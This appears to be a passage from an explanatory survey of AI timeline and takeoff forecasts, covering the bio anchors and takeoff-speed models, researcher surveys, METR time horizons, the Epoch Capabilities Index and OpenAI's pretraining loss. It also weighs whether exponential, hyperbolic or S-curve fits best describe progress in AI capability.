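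Scott Alexander, explaining the model on Astral Codex Ten, repeats a calculation of how fast AI software could improve at full automation. Currently, 20,000 researchers take two years to double its efficiency. If ideas are 100 times harder to find by the time AI matches people, the next doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. But the compute used to train such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, which might complete that work in about a month. Alexander found that this speedup disappears if extra researchers working in parallel add very little, or if tasks that AI can't do delay almost everything else.

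Feedback changed the length of the takeoff much more than its date. Davidson's model gave a median year of 2043 for full automation, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI and about two to faster growth in spending. Even with feedback, the date depends heavily on how fast compute grows before AI can do much of the research.

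### Surveys, and the year 2070

Surveys of AI researchers also gave dates around the middle of the century. Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, they told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

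| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two answers are at least 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. This difference is larger than the gap between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors in the worked example. A survey date near 2060 therefore depends on one particular wording of the question, and even with that wording, the date shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

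The superforecasters' estimates also depended on the definition used. Hadshar reports that they gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. They gave 3.75% for transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' own inputs, gave about 35% by 2070.

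The year 2070 is mostly a deadline that forecasters chose for their questions. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI capable of seeking power over people. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by that date at 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. These estimates cover the whole period up to 2070, so they don't identify that year as the most likely one for a takeoff.

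The window from 2050 to 2070 thus combines Cotra's median, the answers to one survey question, and a common deadline. Forecasts from economic history, such as Roodman's 2047 and Hanson's 2067 to 2075, were close enough to this window to make it look better supported than it was. A more cautious method uses only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI and how much they have invested, without estimating how much compute it needs. Cold Takes gives this method's central estimates as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

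### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't think anyone could get a useful requirement by averaging guesses about something they didn't understand, and he expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, replies that developers mostly improved AI by scaling up compute and making it more efficient, as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, citing test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than 10 times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from test-time compute, which Cotra hadn't modelled. A commenter answered that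 gains from test-time compute are limited, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Both points can be true, and neither shows how much training compute transformative AI needs.

The evolution anchor attracts the most ridicule, because nematodes account for over 90% of it. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. His critic compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but allows a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. Those two possibilities might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. The critic also points out that errors tend to cancel only when each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a total error of less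 than fivefold, but one guess that is wrong by a factor of a billion ruins the answer.

Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was also the mixture of hypotheses, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Errors that cancel out can leave the median intact, but not the rest of the distribution. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2030 came largely from the lowest anchors, and it mattered at least as much as the median to anyone planning ahead.

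The model also leaves out bottlenecks. It estimates when someone could afford a training run, not when someone would complete it, and Cotra thought this made it overstate the chance of very early dates. A reader of the 2022 update noted that the median model would need about 22 trillion pieces of training data, while one estimate put the public supply of text at 3.2 trillion. Developers can partly get round a shortage with audio, video or more compute. Regulation is harder to model, but *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* allows for substantial regulatory delays and gives a median date 20 to 30 years away.

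Forecasters may also adjust their inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. Alexander raised this suspicion about Davidson's model, whose date of 2043 matched informed opinion at the time, though he didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Forecasters naturally recheck their inputs after a strange result but may not after a reasonable one. Davidson's model added a reason for AI to arrive sooner, yet its date was three years later than Cotra's revised one, so at least one of the two forecasts needed to change.

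### Inputs that events have overtaken

Cotra's worst error was in estimating algorithmic progress. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one but not on a goal nobody had yet reached. In the report, Cotra admits to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that admission at the time, mainly to support an argument that the model depended on Moore's law.

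Efficiency at the frontier has improved about 3-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Astral Codex Ten uses, while Cotra expected 1.3-fold. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra also didn't account for training runs getting longer.

Cotra's forecast of raw compute was surprisingly accurate. Its inputs imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Two errors seem to have cancelled out, because computation was cheaper than Cotra had assumed but developers probably spent less than the assumed $1 billion on the largest runs.

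Correcting the efficiency figure makes the crossing in the worked example much earlier. At 3-fold a year, algorithms became 243 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, instead of 4 times, so the largest run of 2025 had an effective compute of about 1.2 × 10²⁹. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI, it reaches the medium-horizon requirement in late 2030 instead of 2045. Raising the requirement by an order of magnitude delays the crossing by about a year.

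Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, made a similar correction to Davidson's model. The original best-guess inputs gave full automation in about 2040. Raising the growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved this to late 2034. Crox also assumed that AI systems from 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³². Together, the changes gave late 2028, and the average across Crox's scenarios was 2030. The growth rate comes from measurements, but Crox concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence.

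Some of the anchors have also failed. On the corrected figures, the largest runs passed the lifetime anchor by 2025 without producing transformative AI. Alexander argues that models now do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out a horizon of seconds. He also argues that a horizon of years seems unnecessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single numbers instead of ranges for important growth rates. A range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates a higher probability, even if the central guess was wrong.

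The corrected date of 2030 still depends on an unverified requirement and on spending that can't keep growing at recent rates for long. More recent forecasters have looked for a target they can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project explains that it originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a fully automated coder would need. This replaced a guess about the brain with an extrapolation from what existing models can do.

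## Have the doubling times of AI capability stayed constant?

Three measures of AI capability have records long enough to show whether progress has been steady: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and pretraining loss. Progress on each has sped up since 2024, but at different times and not clearly more than once.

Forecasts that extend these records depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from a one-hour time horizon to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of full-time work, takes 11 doublings. That would take 6.4 years at METR's 2025 estimate of seven months per doubling, but 3.3 years at its November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months.

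### From seven months to under four

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and corrected others. It then retested 14 models. The table gives the doubling time on each set of tasks and the equivalent annual growth.

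| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

On either set of tasks, growth is faster when the period starts later, so the seven-month figure is an average over years of slower growth and years of faster growth. Changing the tasks also changes the answer. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about two and a quarter hours to just over three and a half. (The two figures for 2019 to 2025 match partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old estimates in both.)

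METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The revised doubling time is within the uncertainty METR reported for the original.

Some of the acceleration since 2024 may also come from unevenness in the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

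The leading models crossed the flat range in 2024. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 5 hours 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The earlier rate probably exaggerates the progress. The later rate covers tasks outside the flat range and is still almost twice as fast as the seven-month trend, so the scale doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

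### Why the horizons are so uncertain

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes has a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each, and measuring how much the horizon varies. The intervals are wide because a handful of long tasks can determine the result. The January revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours, but there are still only 31. METR had timed people completing just 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

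METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) says that a different selection of tasks could often halve or double a model's horizon. There were only about 230 tasks to cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The human times are also rough. About 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4.

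Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model measured at the time, shows how much the analysis can matter when a model is near the end of the scale:

| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The model's horizon falls to 9 hours, even though its record is better, because METR's curve is symmetrical. If a model sometimes fails very easy tasks, its curve is shallow, so it also falls slowly on longer tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

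The same method can also underestimate a horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at the time as 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The post argues that nobody should draw large conclusions about AI timelines from as few as 14 tasks.

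Doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overestimates how long every task takes people by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the time between doublings stays the same.

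An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would finish them unusually fast. The longest tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected in 2026

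*METR Time Horizons*, a post published soon after the January revision, estimated that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The reason was that much of the acceleration seemed to come from reinforcement learning. Companies had spent little on it before 2024, so they could increase that spending very quickly at first. Suppose total training compute grows 5-fold a year while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Reinforcement learning compute then grows about 35-fold a year. Once it makes up half the total, it can't grow much faster than the total, so its growth falls to about 5-fold a year. If reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, horizons should jump ahead of the old trend and then return to something like the old pace.

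Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also expected a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and found that the curve had already passed its point of fastest growth.

By spring 2026, METR could no longer check such predictions with its existing tasks, and in May it warned on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, but that models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement.

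A doubling time of 3.6 months means 10-fold growth a year, the same rate as in the post that predicted a slowdown. Growth had neither slowed nor sped up further by November 2026, though the prediction allowed until the end of 2027 for the slowdown.

The horizons alone would not have settled this. If horizons had grown 10-fold in the year after Claude Opus 4.5, they would have reached 53 hours. If they had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 17. The actual figure of 27 hours lies between the two, but METR measured it on different tasks, and the starting figure could be wrong by a factor of two. A rate fitted to many models is therefore better evidence than a comparison of two.

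Some evidence suggests that horizons are growing more slowly in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to compare the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with extrapolations of METR's trend. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Such a gap doesn't by itself affect the doubling time, for the same reason that a constant error in task lengths doesn't. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which would mean a longer doubling time. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, so this is an early sign of slower growth but not enough to establish a different trend.

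METR's series is therefore best described as speeding up once, in about 2024, when its doubling time fell from seven months or more to roughly three and a half. The doubling time has been fairly steady since then. If growth were still accelerating, doublings would have become shorter during 2026, and METR's November estimate shows no sign of that.

### The index sped up once, in 2024

Steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) means a constant gain in points each year, not a constant doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

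Epoch AI's list of scores makes it possible to check whether the faster rate has itself changed.

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025), neither a reasoning model | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The last two rows are almost identical, so this is an even clearer case of one step up followed by steady progress. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so a modest change of pace within those 21 months could go unnoticed, but another doubling of the rate would be hard to miss.

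The slower rate also covers models released after September 2024, because companies kept releasing models without reasoning for several months. Those later models improved at about the old pace while reasoning models pulled ahead. This suggests that the new training methods caused the step, rather than a general increase in spending or talent.

Developers train reasoning models much more heavily with reinforcement learning than they trained earlier models, mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlike earlier models, reasoning models also write out a long chain of working before they answer, which uses more computing power for each question. Reinforcement learning teaches them to use this working to try different approaches and correct their own mistakes.

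The gains depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Only about a year of WeirdML scores predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration there. Even so, a step of this size in the index doesn't mean that AI began improving twice as fast in every field.

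### Different companies sped up at different times

The industry's steady gain of 14 points a year hides separate changes in individual companies' rates of improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled and its models took over the top of the index, so the trend for the best model became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's rate showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

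Each company would therefore have sped up once, by about the same factor. OpenAI's acceleration and Anthropic's later one don't amount to two doublings of the whole industry's pace, since the leading score isn't rising four times as fast as it did before 2024.

Epoch AI's scores fit this account, though not very firmly. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second rate is only 16 if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released 12 days before Fable 5. Much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration on the public index therefore depends on Fable 5 alone.

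Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, instead attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. The difference matters for forecasts because adopting a training method late produces a single jump, while a feedback loop could produce more.

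### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest and most recent change of pace is in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. In November 2026 Pachocki published this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and found that loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year until then and by about 14% a year afterwards.

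Loss should normally fall more slowly over time, because under the standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute and data, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. At the new rate, however, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than the 0.07 it fell in the previous three and a quarter years.

The size of the change depends on the fit. METR estimates a 4-fold to 10-fold range, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. The measurements may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

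Mowshowitz also raises the problem of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the new one tends to cut text into longer pieces, which are harder to predict. If the published figures don't correct for this, they understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the loss curve before 2026 look too flat. But a change in 2024 wouldn't explain the large drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

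### Was OpenAI catching up?

The flat period before 2026 may matter more than the steep one after it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. If something held back OpenAI's pretraining, the fast improvement that followed could be OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this explanation. OpenAI had widely reported trouble making its pretraining runs larger for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly when the line bends. The company could then apply two years of accumulated improvements, and use computing power it had built up in the meantime, in a few quick steps. The roughly five or six months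 between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks anyone proposing a more exciting explanation should first rule it out.

Anthropic's loss curve is a partial test of gw's explanation, because a company whose pretraining never stalled should have less catching up to do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes that curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's explanation predicts this difference, but it doesn't account for everything, since Anthropic seems to have sped up somewhat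 too. The companies measured loss on different data, so their curves show how each company's loss changed over time but not which company is ahead.

### Why the index did not jump as well

If OpenAI's base models really began improving seven times faster in early 2026, we might expect a similar break in tests of what finished models can do. Neither the ECI nor METR's own combined measure, the METR Capability Index, shows one at that date.

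Loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability while hardly changing loss.

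Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December 2026 that scores depend on how well the base model predicts text, which its loss measures, and how well the finished model uses a long answer to work through a problem. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly by reasoning better at length, so their scores rose while their loss stayed flat. In 2026 the base models improved quickly as well. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

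It could also help explain why the slowdown expected in 2026 didn't happen. Gains from reinforcement learning may have started to fade, as predicted, just as pretraining began to contribute more, keeping total progress at about 14 points a year. Testing this would require measuring separately how much each kind of training adds to a model's scores.

The rate at which OpenAI's loss falls has made one large jump, and less than a year of data follows it, which is too little to show continuing acceleration. The name "constant rate" would fit only the flat years before the jump. Future models should help to distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in its loss should soon slow to something closer to Anthropic's earlier pace. Pachocki expects that AI could instead help to produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, which would steepen the curve again.

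## Can the data tell an exponential from a hyperbola or an S-curve?

AI capability has improved faster since 2024, but so far exponentials, faster-than-exponential curves and S-curves all fit the record about equally well. A forecaster therefore has to decide what shape the curve will take next to predict a takeoff date.

Two growth curves can stay close for years and then diverge widely. Suppose two time-horizon curves both grow 512-fold over three years. The first doubles every four months. The second's doubling time gradually falls from five months to three and a third. They are furthest apart halfway through, when the first is only 37% above the second. But if both trends continue for another three years, the second ends up 12 times as high as the first.

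Real measurements are too rough to reveal a 37% difference. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that a single model's measured horizon can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Averaging over many models helps, but METR's interval for the average doubling time since 2023 still ran from 107 to 161 days, which is as wide as the entire change in doubling time on the second curve.

S-curves are even harder to pin down. The standard one is

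A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date when A reaches half of it. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly Ke^(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling K and moving t₀ one doubling time later leaves that expression unchanged. If the doubling time is four months, a ceiling 1,000 times higher moves the halfway date by only 40 months and hardly alters the early part of the curve. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its horizons, since small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

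A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a curve, because a curve with more adjustable constants can usually get closer to the points, even if they bend only by chance. A better test is to hide the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one comes closest to the hidden points.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026, fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

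| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Two straight lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and to the rest |
| A line with at most one break | a + bt, with a possible change of slope |
| Slightly accelerating line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

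For METR's data, Epoch AI fitted these formulas to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means ordinary exponential growth and the curve labelled "exponential" is a double exponential. The curve labelled "hyperbola" makes the logarithm infinite at t₀, so the horizon grows much faster near that date than it would under an ordinary hyperbola, C/(t* − t). The ordinary hyperbola was not among the eight formulas, so the test provides little evidence about whether the growth exponent r for time horizons is above 1.

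Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only four or five points, using models up to January 2024 for the time horizons and up to June 2024 for the ECI. It measured how far each curve missed the later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether the best curve changed when it left out a single model or a tenth of the days.

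Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on all three measures, and Epoch AI concluded it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

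Six months is a short test for telling the curves apart, since the two in the made-up example differ by only 27% six months after the data end. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line for them. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will now follow a straight line until something else changes.

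Progress on WeirdML was fast, even though it didn't accelerate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into time horizons, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Growth may have slowed, since the horizons imply a doubling time of about four months before o1-preview and six and a half months after it. With only ten record-setting models, that difference could easily be noise.

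### Four shapes and their dates

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results on individual tasks. METR's standard method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis gives each task its own difficulty and each AI model its own ability, as examiners do when comparing students who answered different questions. It then assumes that ability follows one of four curves over time.

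All four fitted about equally well, including when the analysis predicted each result from the others. They gave these average dates for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, a level the post takes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder:

| Path of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, so horizons grow exponentially | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
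| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. Each interval assumes its own curve is right. The linear forecast alone makes a 125-year horizon before June 2031 look very unlikely, but the quadratic fits just as well and puts the average date 18 months before then.

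The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the fit favoured faster. But the S-curve, in which growth is about to slow sharply, fitted the same data equally well. METR's latest figure of 27 hours doesn't rule out the S-curve, because it is far short of a month.

The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of dates the analyst considers plausible, called the prior. The data normally narrow this range, but here they barely changed it, so any date the analysis gave for the singularity would have come from the analyst's assumptions.

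A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out the oldest models, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, and none fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

The date also depends on the required success rate and how it is defined. On the linear curve, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 for a task picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR staff questioned the size of this gap. For a model they took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's own figure was 42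 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

### An S-curve with its steepest point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most detailed case for a slowdown. They took the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks and fitted the formula

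horizon = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the model's release date and the other letters are constants. On the fitted curve, growth in hours was fastest on 6 June 2025 and had been slowing since.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, the record-setting models on either side of that date, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

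The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the most weight to the newest models, which have the longest horizons. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting one minute for a model whose horizon is two seconds, a 30-fold mistake, adds less than 1. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

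They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part is what a model can do without a long chain of reasoning. The base and reasoning parts each follow their own S-curve. In the fit, the base part was steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning part would be steepest in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

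The idea behind this model is plausible, since aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, each of which levelled off before a better one replaced it. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several evenly spaced S-curves together gives something close to exponential growth until the last one levels off. In their proof, however, the percentage growth rate falls each time one of the S-curves flattens, whereas the growth of METR's horizons sped up in 2024.

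Later measurements are strong evidence against the three-hour ceiling. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15. The interval for that estimate extended below two hours, so it wouldn't have ruled out the ceiling alone. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate for that model, 7 hours 11 minutes, is about twice the ceiling.

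The two-part model has also done poorly. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, they would have reached about 7 hours in July 2026, when the curve was supposed to start levelling off. Opus 4.6 had already passed 7 hours in February, and Kinniment and colleagues measured still longer horizons in November, though they used new tasks, which makes the comparison less exact. The seven-month exponential was also too slow, since it gives about 10.5 hours for November, when METR measured 27 hours.

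Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also allowed for another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which would keep growth going. That makes the general idea hard to refute, because anyone can explain continued growth by adding another S-curve. The ICML 2026 conference version, *Position*, has a firmer title, stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but it repeats that the aim was not a rigorous forecast and calls for better ways to evaluate capabilities.

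Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this paper at the top of a list of cases in which forecasters declared an S-curve too early. Official forecasters kept predicting that yearly solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out sooner than they did. Exponential growth always ends eventually, but we can't tell when from that fact alone.

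The post recommends Lindy's law for someone with no idea what drives a trend. This is the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has so far. Counting from 2019, AI progress would have an even chance of continuing for another seven years and a 22% chance of changing within two. But the rule measures time since the trend last changed, and time horizons changed pace in 2024, so it could equally give an even chance of another change within about two years. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

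### Hyperbolas that always supply a date

In August 2025, soon after METR published GPT-5's time horizon, an online commentator fitted a hyperbola to METR's data:

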